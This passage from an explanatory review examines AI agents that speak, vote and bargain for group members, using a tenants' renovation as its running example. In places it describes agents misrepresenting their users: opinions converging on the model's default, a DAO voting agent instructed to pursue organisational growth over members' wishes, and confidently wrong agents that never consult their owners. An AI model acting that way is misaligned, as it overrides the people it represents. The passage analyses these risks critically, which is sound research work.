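In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly closer to everyone else's, with a correlation of 0.15. Chen and colleagues' formula would produce this pattern if the model's default outweighed what the agent knew about its user. A quirk of one model probably does not explain the pattern, because the agents hosted elsewhere presumably ran on a wider range of models and their opinions were just as alike.

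These figures are weak evidence. The interview row covers only 33 opinions, and users who agree to an interview may hold more unusual views than those who let their agent write without one. Similarity between opinions is also an indirect measure of how well each one reflects its user's views. Neighbours who all want new windows should have similar opinions, and an agent could write a highly original opinion that its user would reject. A better test would show each user the opinion written for them alongside a few others and ask which one was theirs.

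Users could have supplied some of that evidence by correcting their agents, but few did. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been content with what their agents wrote or never have read it. The records don't show which, so an association should not assume that members approve of an opinion because they haven't corrected it.

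In the few corrections they made, users toned down claims that were too strong, such as changing "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", and added considerations the agent had left out. One user said they did not understand a passage and asked for something simpler. These overstatements and omissions seem to result from instructions that forbid hedging and two-sided answers, although *Habermolt* does not test this. Only 12 exchanges are on record, and an email that highlighted risky actions prompted about half of them, so they cannot show how common each error is.

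Correcting the agent's memory changes only what it writes in future. Opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay as they are until the user finds and edits each one. The software also cannot distinguish between a user correcting the agent's mistake and a user changing their mind. This matters to the tenants because a string of mistakes would mean that the agent had misread other households too, while a change of mind concerns only one household.

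### Agreement without content

Low and Duys found that when agents compete to write what everyone can accept, bland statements tend to win. *Habermolt* measures this by comparing ten ways of producing a group statement, using the opinions from ten debates. Two AI judges, one a GPT model and one a Claude model, read each agent's profile and opinion and decided whether a method's statement represented that agent better than a baseline. The baseline was a statement that a single AI call had written from all the opinions. The judges also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something close to drafted law. The platform's own method came out as the most representative, and a single AI call with instructions to be specific as the most actionable:

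| Method | Preferred to baseline, GPT judge | Preferred to baseline, Claude judge | Actionability, GPT judge | Actionability, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's Schulze ranking | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One AI call told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |

A rating of 2 means a direction without specifics. For the tenants, an example would be "the works should be affordable and cause little disruption". Most households could support that, but it gives their agent no specific terms to propose to the landlord.

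*Habermolt* concludes that there is a trade-off between representativeness and actionability, but the judges disagreed sharply about its size. Asking for specifics lowered the statement's support by six percentage points according to the Claude judge, while the GPT judge found that it lost most of its support. The size of the trade-off remains unknown because the study covered only ten debates and had no human ratings. It may be small enough for a group to ask for specifics and lose little agreement.

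### Why matching the majority proves little

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, in which an AI agent voted in simulation on 3,382 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Arbitrum, where Event Horizon's agents cast real votes. The agent read each proposal, the forum discussion, the voting pattern, the results of similar proposals and market data before choosing an option. Its choice matched the final result 92.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 76.6 percent for human voters who had taken part in at least five votes.

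Most of these votes were lopsided, however, with the winning option taking 94 percent of the voting power on average. On the 156 contested proposals, where the winner had 60 percent or less, the agent matched the result 54.2 percent of the time. It matched 58.1 percent of those with two options and 42.1 percent of those with more. The agent's overall success depended little on knowing how the vote was going, since it still matched 91.7 percent of results when it voted at the start, without the discussion or the running tally.

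Capponi and colleagues think the result supports using the agent as a substitute for an average voter. But a member who votes against the majority has not made a mistake, and an agent that corrects the vote as if it were one no longer represents that member. Suppose the tenants vote on ten packages, and each time the same 90 households vote yes and the same 10 vote no. An agent that always votes yes matches every result and 90 percent of individual votes, but it always misrepresents the ten dissenting households, which have the most to lose from bad representation.

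The agent's instructions also rule out any conclusion about members' views, because they tell it to choose whatever maximises the organisation's long-term growth, which a member may not want. A tenants' agent with the equivalent instruction would favour whatever was best for the building, including works that some households could not afford.

### Predicting individuals

Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), compares predictions with individuals' own choices. Its first chapter reprints a 2024 study in which 267 Brazilians chose between pairs of policies from the two main presidential candidates' programmes. Researchers trained language models on data from half of the participants, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 76.7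 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The models usually did better than a rule that assumed people would back everything their own candidate proposed.

The models were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one. If the same held among the tenants, the agent would represent the educated households most reliably. The models are several generations old and had no information about the participants' past choices, so a current agent with a real profile may well do better. The dissertation does not report a newer test on individual citizens.

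Predictions worked better for the group as a whole. The choices of a random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75 percent. So an agent that had interviewed a few households might estimate what the whole building would accept well enough to prepare a first draft, though it would still not have answers from the households it had skipped.

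The dissertation's newer chapter takes a more cautious approach to individuals. Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors built agents for Swiss lawmakers from 20 years of speeches, votes and documents. Each agent had to start its discussion of a bill from its lawmaker's recorded vote, so the AI supplied reasons but could not change the position. On 12 bills that later went to a popular vote, the agents' statements often covered more of a party's internal factions than its official press release did, mainly in left-wing and centre-leaning parties. The agents, rather than the lawmakers, rated the statements. An association could still use the method by fixing each household's position from its own answer and having the AI explain it to the others.

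### Buterin's proposal: infer, and ask when unsure

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal voting agents for members of DAOs, who face more votes than they can follow. Each agent would infer its owner's view and vote accordingly, but would ask the owner when it was unsure and the issue mattered. Members who now ignore most votes would then have some influence on the outcomes.

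The objection is that the agent has to recognise its own uncertainty. An agent that is wrong but confident never asks, and its owner has no reason to check. Low and Duys likewise think that a personal agent must learn to tell a real basis for speaking from a guess. Habermolt already instructs agents to join only debates they know enough about and to admit when they have no clear position. Yet two-thirds of the opinions in one debate opened with the same words. Nearly all the agents there had a memory that *Habermolt* counts as substantial, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

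Confident errors do the most damage when they favour the same side. Suppose 60 households oppose a package, 40 support it, and agents that never ask get a quarter of the households wrong. If the agents get a quarter of each side wrong, the count becomes 55 against and 45 in favour, and the package still fails a majority vote. If they instead record 25 opponents as supporters because the underlying model is biased towards renovations, the package passes by 65 to 35. Asking more households would help only if the agents knew which ones they had got wrong.

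The association can test for this before it lets any agent vote. Each agent predicts its household's answers to 20 or so questions and gives a confidence for each, then the household answers them. About 90 percent of the predictions made with 90 percent confidence should be right. If only 70 percent are, the agents will ask their households too rarely. The test takes some of the time that agents are meant to save, and good results on small questions may not carry over to a rent rise.

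Someone also has to decide which issues matter. A night-shift worker may care more about the hours of drilling than about half a percentage point on the rent, and an agent could easily rank the rent higher. The committee can leave less of this to judgement by listing subjects on which agents must always ask, such as the rent, works inside the home and moving out. It also needs a rule for owners who do not reply, because asking does not protect owners who are too busy to answer if the agent then votes on its guess.

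Buterin's proposal suits a body that holds many small votes better than it suits the tenants, who face one large decision. A package that will set the rent for years justifies a ten-minute interview with each household. Inferring members' views would be more useful during the talks, when the landlord offers something the interviews didn't cover, such as a smaller rise in return for a longer building period. The agent could estimate which households would object and ask them first, before replying to the landlord.

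## Drafting terms that a divided group will endorse

After collecting the views of the 100 households, the agent has to turn them into a text that most households can support. Averaging the answers would produce a rent figure but no list of works, and adopting the largest group's wishes would ignore everyone else. Researchers have used language models to write a single statement for the whole group, several statements that cover its main camps, or a text that gains the support of one small group after another until a majority backs it.

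### The Habermas Machine, step by step

Much of this work goes back to the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on people in the United Kingdom. The machine copies a practice called caucusing, in which a mediator meets each person privately and then makes a proposal that everyone might accept. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

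1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, without seeing anyone else's.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
3. A smaller model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. Software counts the predicted rankings as ballots, using the same Schulze method as Habermolt, and keeps the winner. It runs this simulated election several times, so that participants have more than one statement to compare.
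5. The participants rate and rank the winning statements themselves. Their real rankings decide the first draft.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of the draft. The machine uses the critiques, the draft and the original opinions to produce revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the first draft and the winning revision.

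The drafting model was trained on statements that participants had rated highly in earlier rounds of the exercise, and the predicting model was trained on participants' rankings from those rounds.

Suppose a tenant writes that she can pay a little more but works nights and cannot sleep through drilling. The predicting model should then rank any candidate that ignores working hours low on her ballot. If it predicts her ranking wrongly, the candidate she would have liked best may lose in step 4. She would never find out, because participants see only the winners.

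### What the experiments found

The experiments took place in 2023 and involved 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent.

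The machine's lead over the human mediators was modest, and those mediators were amateurs. They also had no critique phase, so the test compared first drafts only. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

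The critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first draft 64 to 68 percent of the time. People might prefer a text because they have worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received them for only some of the revised statements. Groups ranked the statements revised with the critiques higher than those revised without them.

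To measure whether people moved closer together, the researchers compared how many members of each group agreed and disagreed with a position before and after the session:

group agreement = | % who agree − % who disagree |

A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60, so one person moving from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one such switch for every five group discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that ended up all on one side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

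Another 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. So reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce the shift. The shift may not have required the machine, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

Revised statements gave minorities more weight than their share of the group, but opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Tessler and colleagues converted each opinion and statement into numbers, placed it on a line between "agree" and "disagree", and estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority, which made up 29 percent of a divided group on average. First drafts gave the minority a weight of 0.29 and revised statements gave it 0.36, probably because the minority critiqued drafts that leaned towards the majority.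 The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

The weight measures how close the wording is to each side's views, which can differ from what the minority gets. If the tenants' statement added that "many of us have serious doubts about any rise", it could score closer to the opponents' views without reducing anyone's rent.

Because most participants came from an online recruitment platform, the researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Endorsement was similarly high and agreement rose again. On five of the nine questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. For instance, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change.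 The researchers found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements caused the shifts. But participants received no expert evidence, and the machine cannot check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may agree on something false.

### The 2026 reassessment

Several of the same researchers returned to the machine in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), which they first presented in April 2025 and posted in January 2026. They judge the machine against what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma: it is hard to include many people, give them all an equal voice and have them think carefully at the same time. They still consider it promising, but identify weaknesses at each stage.

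Counting the predicted ballots equally is fair only if they are equally accurate for everyone. The model's predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. For 100 households this would take fairly little effort, and it would let members see a stage that is hidden from them in the original procedure.

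The candidates may also be too similar. The original system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure variety. If none of the 16 candidates offers help to households that cannot afford the rise, that option cannot win the election.

The experiments used groups of at most five. In a much larger group, a system designed to win endorsement might produce short, bland statements, the kind Low and Duys saw when agents competed on Habermolt. It is also harder to check whether a summary of 1,000 opinions includes any that nobody expressed.

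Tessler and colleagues propose solving this by working in layers. The tenants could form ten tables of ten households, and the machine would write a statement for each table and then look for common ground among the ten statements. Members could inspect the text at both levels. The researchers have not tested this, and it could hurt a minority that is spread evenly across the tables. If 30 households oppose any rise and each table has three of them, the machine may mention their objection only in passing in each table's statement, then drop it in the second round.

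### Generative social choice: several statements instead of one

A single statement can hide divisions within a group. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write a slate, a short list of statements that each express a complete point of view. Every large enough subgroup of like-minded people has a claim to be represented on the slate.

Their guarantee, balanced justified representation, applies to a slate of k statements for n people. The procedure matches each person to one statement, with about n/k people per statement. The slate satisfies the guarantee if nobody can find a group S, a statement α and a level of satisfaction θ such that:

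- S contains at least n/k people;
- everyone in S would rate α at θ or higher;
- everyone in S rates the statement they were matched with below θ.

With 100 households and four statements, a group needs 25 members to have a claim. Suppose 50 households want the full programme, 30 want urgent repairs with no rent rise, and 20 want the works to start a year later. The 30 households that oppose a rise would all rate "urgent repairs only, no rise" at 8 out of 10 or higher. The guarantee also covers any 25 of them, so at most 24 can end up with a statement they rate below 8. The 20 households that want a delay have no claim unless the association asks for five statements, which lowers the requirement to 20 members.

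The procedure writes one statement at a time. It looks for the statement whose 25th-highest rating among the unmatched households is as high as possible, matches it with the 25 households that rate it highest, and repeats the process with the rest. To see why this works, consider the first round in which any of the 30 opponents is matched. All 30 were still unmatched when that round began, so "urgent repairs only, no rise" would have had a 25th-highest rating of at least 8. The procedure chose a statement that did at least as well, so every household matched with it, including the opponent, rates it 8 or higher.

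The proof assumes that the language model always finds the best possible statement and knows exactly how each person would rate it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls the method the only one at the time with a verifiable guarantee of representation. In practice, the guarantee holds only as far as the model's predictions are accurate, so Fish and colleagues test the predictions separately.

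The researchers also tried the whole process on abortion policy. The system wrote five statements from the opinions of 100 US residents, and the researchers then divided 100 other residents into five equal groups and matched each group with a statement. Of these 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. The result is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it covers only the statement matched with each person, so it does not show how many people could have accepted the other four.

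The blocs must be equal in size so that a slate doesn't mislead readers about how many people hold each view. The follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) gives the example of a slate with one statement in favour of a position and one against. Under a weaker rule without this requirement, that slate could pass even if far more people held one view than the other.

A landlord can sign only one package, so a slate of statements cannot replace the draft, but it is useful before talks begin. A committee that has seen four statements by then knows that 30 households want no rise, and it can check each later draft against what those households asked for.

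### AI-generated compromises: building a majority for one text

Neither method asks whether people would rather have the text than nothing, which is the question that a ratification vote will put to the tenants. Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, build it into their acceptance rule. Each member has an ideal text, and the distance between texts stands for how much the member dislikes the difference. A member accepts a proposal if

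distance(ideal, proposal) < distance(ideal, status quo)

Suppose the rent rise is the only issue and the status quo is 0 percent. A household whose ideal is 3 percent accepts anything above 0 and below 6. It would accept 5.5 percent even though it would much prefer 3, so the rule gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the proposal.

Every member begins as a coalition of one. An AI mediator picks two coalitions with similar positions and suggests a text between them, closer to the larger one. Members who accept move to a new coalition around that text, and the process repeats until one coalition contains a majority. If three households stand at 2 percent and one at 6, the size-weighted average is 3 percent. (The formula that Briman and colleagues print for this step would actually return the larger coalition's own position. Their simulations with text use the average.)

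Stopping at a majority can leave out people who would have agreed. In a three-member example from Briman and colleagues, B and C unite around a compromise and the process ends, because two out of three is a majority. The distances in the example put member A at most 4 units from that compromise and 9 from the status quo, so A would have accepted it, but the mediator never asks. A tenants' agent should keep seeking support after the 51st household agrees, since a package with 80 supporters is safer in a vote and easier to live with afterwards.

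Briman and colleagues tested the process on sentences of up to 15 words about global warming, with between 10 and 1,000 simulated members. When the language model wrote ten possible compromises at each step and the software picked the one closest to the average, a majority formed after about five rounds. It took 7.5 rounds with only one compromise per step, and about 42 with random sentences. So most of the gain came from having a model blend the two texts, and a smaller part came from choosing among several blends.

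When members accepted only texts they preferred to the status quo and could leave their coalition only if enough of its other members also approved, some runs had still not produced a majority after 10,000 rounds. An association with disciplined factions might get stuck in the same way. The process converged under every other combination of settings.

The simulations involved no people, and their measure of distance is a particular worry for contracts. The software treats texts as close if they have similar meanings according to a general-purpose language tool. "The rent will rise by 4 percent" and "the rent will rise by 14 percent" would probably count as close, although few tenants would consider them so. An association that used the method would have to compare rents, dates and days of building work as numbers.

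### The missing argument between people

All three methods look for a text that suits people's existing preferences. Critics think this misses the point of deliberation, which is to let people change one another's minds. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes the most detailed case against the Habermas Machine. He argues that it treats preferences as formed before the process starts. Participants write and rank alone, so nobody has to justify a position to anyone else or hear it challenged. He concludes that a process without an exchange of arguments is not deliberation.

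Palomo Hernández also objects to the emphasis on agreement. The machine always produces a winning statement, so a group cannot conclude that its positions are irreconcilable. He considers this a misreading of Habermas, who held that people must be open to agreement when they argue but need not reach it, and that any result must remain open to challenge.

One of his criticisms applies better to an older system. He describes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian, meaning that it adds up everyone's predicted satisfaction and picks the statement with the highest total. A 2022 predecessor worked that way. The 2024 machine combines rankings, so a participant who feels strongly about a statement gets no more weight than one with a mild preference.

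The evidence on fixed preferences is mixed. The machine takes each person's preferences as given when it predicts their ballot. But participants changed their minds over the session, whereas people who only read each other's opinions did not move towards agreement overall. Palomo Hernández attributes the change to the machine imposing a likely agreement on people rather than to argument among them. However, participants in Tessler and colleagues' experiments moved no further towards the majority when they had seen more statements that favoured its view. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to explain the change, though this result doesn't show that reasons persuaded anyone.

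The lack of argument between people is harder to dispute, because the machine works through private contact with each person. Tessler and colleagues address the same concern in their reassessment, though they do not mention Palomo Hernández. They write that people may be more honest in private, when they need not worry about what others will think. They also accept that people may lose trust and empathy, and leave open whether a good proposal needs either. After the experiments, most participants reported learning about other viewpoints, and they almost never felt pushed towards a particular one. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experimental results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

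The experiments cannot settle this, because none compared the machine with people talking to each other. Like the machine, the human mediators worked from written opinions, and the people who rated each other's opinions never held a discussion. Researchers could test this directly by giving some groups the machine, others an hour of in-person discussion with a facilitator, and a third set both, then checking some months later whether members still accepted the outcome.

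On agreement, the researchers answer that common ground can include a clear account of what divides the group, such as "we agree on new windows but not on who should pay for them". They also see the machine's statements as proposals that people may reject. An association can apply both answers by adding "none of these speaks for us" to the ballot in step 5. It can also hold a meeting between the first draft and the critiques, where a household that opposes any rise can question the neighbours who want one.

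### Why endorsing a statement is weaker than accepting terms

The experiments with human participants asked for their opinions on questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age. A household can endorse a statement about a renovation and still vote against the terms that follow from it.

The main difference is cost. Agreeing that "the works should be affordable" costs a tenant nothing, whereas a 4 percent rise on a rent of €1,000 a month costs €480 a year. People often overstate what they would pay when they don't have to pay it, which economists call hypothetical bias. "Affordable" may also mean 2 percent to one household and 6 percent to another, so both can sincerely endorse the word despite disagreeing, until the draft contains a number.

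People can endorse a statement for reasons that would not lead them to accept a contract. Tessler and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that some participants may have backed a statement because they saw it as the outcome of a fair process, even if it did not fully match their own view. Such support is a good reason to let a text describe what the group thinks, but a tenant who considers a package a fair summary of the building's views may still be unable to pay the new rent.

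The alternatives also differ. People preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's in 56 percent of comparisons, whereas a household voting on the package compares it with no renovation and no rise. Briman and colleagues use the second kind of comparison, but only with simulated members.

Wording can also satisfy a group without protecting the rights of the person a plan harms. Ninety-nine households may endorse a plan that leaves the hundredth without a kitchen for three weeks. Their support is not that household's consent, however carefully worded the text is about the disruption.

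Money also gives people a reason to misstate their views. A household that would pay 4 percent may write that it can afford only 1, hoping to lower the figure in the draft. The reassessment acknowledges that the machine assumes people state their opinions sincerely, that repeated use could teach some participants to manipulate it, and that nobody knows whether people would take part in good faith if the result had real political consequences.

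The association can get better evidence by putting specific terms into the statement before asking households to endorse it. Instead of "affordable works with little disruption", the statement could specify a 4 percent rise from March in return for new windows, with no drilling before 9 a.m. and no more than 15 days of work in any home. Each household would say whether it prefers those terms to no renovation. The answers would still be hypothetical, but a household that says no could name the term it objects to while the agent can still ask the landlord to change it.

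## When each person can accept, edit or reject the AI's proposal

A household that objects to a term may want to rewrite it rather than reject it. The association could send the agent's draft on working hours or start dates to each household to accept, edit or reject before the whole package goes to a vote. This gives people control, but their edits could make a good draft worse. The most direct evidence comes from *Choose Your Agent*, an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues gave people the same AI as an Advisor, a Coach and a Delegate and measured how much money they made.

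### The chip-trading game

The 243 participants played online in 81 groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everybody, but each player had private values for the other colours. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced the game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* and drew those values at random between $0.10 and $1.00.

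On each turn, one player offered chips of one colour in exchange for chips of another, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade. A game lasted nine turns, so each player made three offers and answered six. Players earned $10 for taking part, plus a bonus based on the value they had gained.

Every group played one game with each mode of assistance, in varying order, and players could ignore the AI on any turn. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, instructed to gain as much as possible for its user and to avoid very small trades.

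The main measure was scaled group surplus, the group's total gain divided by the largest total it could have reached with everyone's values known and nobody left worse off. The AI scored 0.595 when it played all three seats in simulation, compared with 0.537 for groups of people without AI in the earlier study. The margin is modest, though Zhu and colleagues call the AI superhuman on this basis. Statistical agents that Qian and colleagues built specially for the game scored between 0.74 and 0.80.

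### How a trade makes both sides richer

Suppose Ana values blue chips at $0.20 each, Ben values them at $0.90, and both value green chips at $0.50. Ana offers 6 blue chips for 6 green ones. If Ben accepts, Ana gives up $1.20 worth of blue and receives $3.00 worth of green, so she gains $1.80. Ben gives up $3.00 and receives $5.40, so he gains $2.40. Together they gain $4.20, or $0.70 per blue chip, because Ben values each one $0.70 more than Ana does.

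If Ana cautiously offers only 3 chips for 3, the total gain halves to $2.10. If she asks for 8 green chips instead of 6, she takes another dollar of Ben's gain but leaves the total unchanged. The size of the trade therefore determines their total gain, and the exchange rate determines how they split it.

Qian and colleagues found that people tended to offer one chip for one, even though they were playing against anonymous strangers. This habit doesn't hurt Ana and Ben, but it can rule out good trades. If Ana valued blue chips at $0.60, she would lose $0.10 on every one she swapped for a green chip, but trading 5 blue chips for 7 green ones would leave her $0.50 better off and Ben $1.00 better off.

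### What people preferred and what they earned

Forty-four percent of participants would choose the Advisor again, 19 percent would choose the Delegate, 15 percent preferred the Coach and 21 percent wanted no AI. Many who chose the Advisor thought it had helped them play better, and some also valued having the last word. "I also like that I still have full control," one wrote. Those who wanted no AI mostly cited control and distrust. Before the games, they had rated their own ability lower than the other participants rated theirs.

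The groups' earnings ranked the modes differently:

| AI available in the game | Change in scaled group surplus, compared with no AI | p-value | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| Coach | +0.026 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Advisor | +0.006 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Testing three modes makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a correction that multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three, which puts the Delegate's result above 0.05.

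The results suggest that the Delegate has an advantage but don't establish it. Zhu and colleagues state more strongly in their abstract that participants gained most with the Delegate and that delegation benefited even people who didn't use it, and the averages do point that way.

The comparison with no AI has another weakness, because those groups came from the earlier study and were not part of the random assignment. Zhu and colleagues write that the pay was identical, with a $10 base, but Qian and colleagues report a $4 base. The number of groups is also puzzling, because the earlier study had 72 only if one counts all three versions of its game, with two, three and four colours. People captured less of the possible gain in the harder versions, so if the new games used a different mix, some of the Delegate's advantage could come from that.

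Comparing the Delegate with the Advisor avoids this problem because every group played with both. In a supplementary analysis that also adjusted for how often people used the AI, a player's share of the possible gain was 0.030 lower with the Advisor than with the Delegate, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.277).

### Did people's edits cost them money?

Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate did better because nobody could interfere with its offers. In Advisor games, players asked the AI for help with 55 percent of their offers. They sent 70.6 percent of its suggestions unchanged and edited the rest. About half of the edits made the trade smaller, and just over a third made it larger. The Coach had even less influence. Players changed only 30.5 percent of their offers after hearing its comments, and they kept 96 percent of their original decisions to accept or decline.

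This account doesn't explain the difference between the two modes, because the real edits were much smaller than Ana's, which halved her trade. On average, an edit removed 0.58 chips from an offer of about 12 or 13, and trades were slightly larger in Advisor games (11.7 chips) than in Delegate games (11.2). Ignoring the AI doesn't explain the difference either, because players wrote a larger share of offers themselves in Delegate games (52 percent) than in Advisor games (45 percent).

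The value of the completed trades points to a different source:

| AI available in the game | Trades completed | Joint gain per trade | Joint gain per trade when a person wrote the offer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 324 | $2.94 | $2.68 |
| Coach | 372 | $2.82 | $2.75 |
| Delegate | 352 | $3.20 | $3.11 |

These averages imply that an accepted offer the AI had helped with was worth roughly $3.20 in Advisor games and $3.30 in Delegate games. The difference is small, given that people could edit the AI's offers only in Advisor games. Most of the Delegate's lead over the Advisor came from offers that people wrote without help, so harmful edits to AI suggestions can't account for most of it.

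Zhu and colleagues suggest that people wrote better offers by hand when a Delegate was available because it acted as a "market maker", putting forward bold offers that improved trading for the whole group. Players who never used it for their own offers captured 21.8 percent of their group's possible gain on average, compared with 17.9 percent for players in the earlier games without AI. This difference is also not statistically significant in the corrected test (p = 0.16).

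Advisor games had about as many good AI offers as Delegate games, yet players who ignored the Advisor did slightly worse than players without AI. Good offers alone therefore don't seem to be enough to improve everyone's results, and Zhu and colleagues accept that self-selection explains at least part of the effect in Delegate games. Good bargainers may have refused to let a Delegate play their turns and done well on their own, but been willing to look at an Advisor's suggestions. Randomly requiring some players to delegate would help separate self-selection from the effect of the AI's offers.

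### Lost value or protected fairness

Even if edits do lower earnings, they may have benefits that the game does not score. Zhu and colleagues argue that an even swap can signal good faith and help people keep cooperating. The tenants will depend on their landlord for repairs long after the renovation, so a committee might sensibly edit an offer to give up the last half percentage point. The AI in the game was not told to consider the longer relationship, because its instructions mentioned only its user's gain.

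But the experiment provides little support for that argument. The players were strangers in a single session, so they had no relationship to protect, and the measures of success did not include trust or perceived fairness. The players may have brought a habit of even swaps from daily life, where it is useful, into a game where it didn't help. Testing this would require repeated games between the same partners and a record of who later refuses to deal with whom.

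Removing people altogether did not clearly improve the score. Groups with access to the Delegate scored 0.621, with people still writing about half of the offers, while the AI scored 0.595 when it played every seat. The difference is within the margin of error.

The Delegate also did not clearly enrich its users at other people's expense. Its users captured 20.1 percent of the possible gain, while non-users in the same games captured 21.8 percent. This comparison is also hard to interpret because people chose whether to use the Delegate. Zhu and colleagues leave it to later work to properly measure how evenly trades split the gains.

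### Sixty seconds to decide

Players had 60 seconds per turn, including the roughly 10 seconds the AI took to reply. The Coach took the longest to use, at 35 to 40 seconds, because a player had to draft an offer, wait for comments, read them and revise. The Delegate acted as soon as it had an answer. Some players may have skipped the Advisor or the Coach because they were short of time, and others may have sent a suggestion they had barely read. People with more time, such as a tenant with a week to consider a draft, would probably edit differently.

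Each person also used each mode for only one game. Trust in a Delegate could grow over months of good results or collapse after one bad deal, and a single session of just under an hour can't show either. Players may also have carried lessons from one game into the next. Someone who had watched the Delegate make large trades might have made similar ones by hand in a later game.

The game also hid which offers came from an AI. A landlord who knows that an AI wrote the tenants' offer may look for a trap in it, or push harder, expecting the AI to give way. Much stronger models than Gemini 2.5 Flash are now available, so the gap in this experiment is weak evidence of how much people would lose by editing a current agent's proposals.

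### Algorithm aversion

Zhu and colleagues consider algorithm aversion the simplest explanation for the Advisor's popularity. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even when it makes fewer than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether letting people change the algorithm's answers would reduce this reluctance.

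In their first study, 288 people predicted how 20 real students had ranked on a maths test, and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When they had to take the model's predictions as they were, 32 percent chose to use it. The share rose to 76 percent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, and to 73 percent when they could overrule half of the predictions entirely.

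A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much they could adjust the model's predictions. Only 47 percent used the model when they could change nothing, compared with 71, 71 and 68 percent when they could adjust its predictions by up to 10, 5 or 2 points. So people wanted some control over the result but didn't seem to care much how much they had. Those allowed to adjust by up to 2 points changed the predictions by only 1.3 on average.

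In these studies, participants who could adjust the model predicted more accurately than those who could not, because more of them used it. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people who could adjust the model were more satisfied and more likely to use an algorithm again.

The chip game fits this pattern only in part. Players said they preferred the Advisor to the Delegate by more than two to one, but they used it only slightly more, for 55 percent of their offers compared with 49 percent for the Delegate. That gap is much smaller than the one between 32 and 76 percent. Algorithm aversion may therefore explain players' stated preferences better than their behavior. The tasks also differ, since a student's test result is a fact that a prediction can get wrong, while whether an offer is good depends on how another person will respond to it.

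In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Dietvorst and colleagues note that in their earlier work, most people chose the algorithm if they had not seen it perform. Tenants may therefore trust their agent too much at first and too little after they first see it make a mistake.

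Replications have mostly supported the finding on adjustments. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* reports a replication that only partly confirmed the effect and had problems with reproducibility. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a version in which some participants could see how the model reached its predictions, and again finds that people were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its predictions. No 2026 replication with current AI agents seems to have appeared yet.

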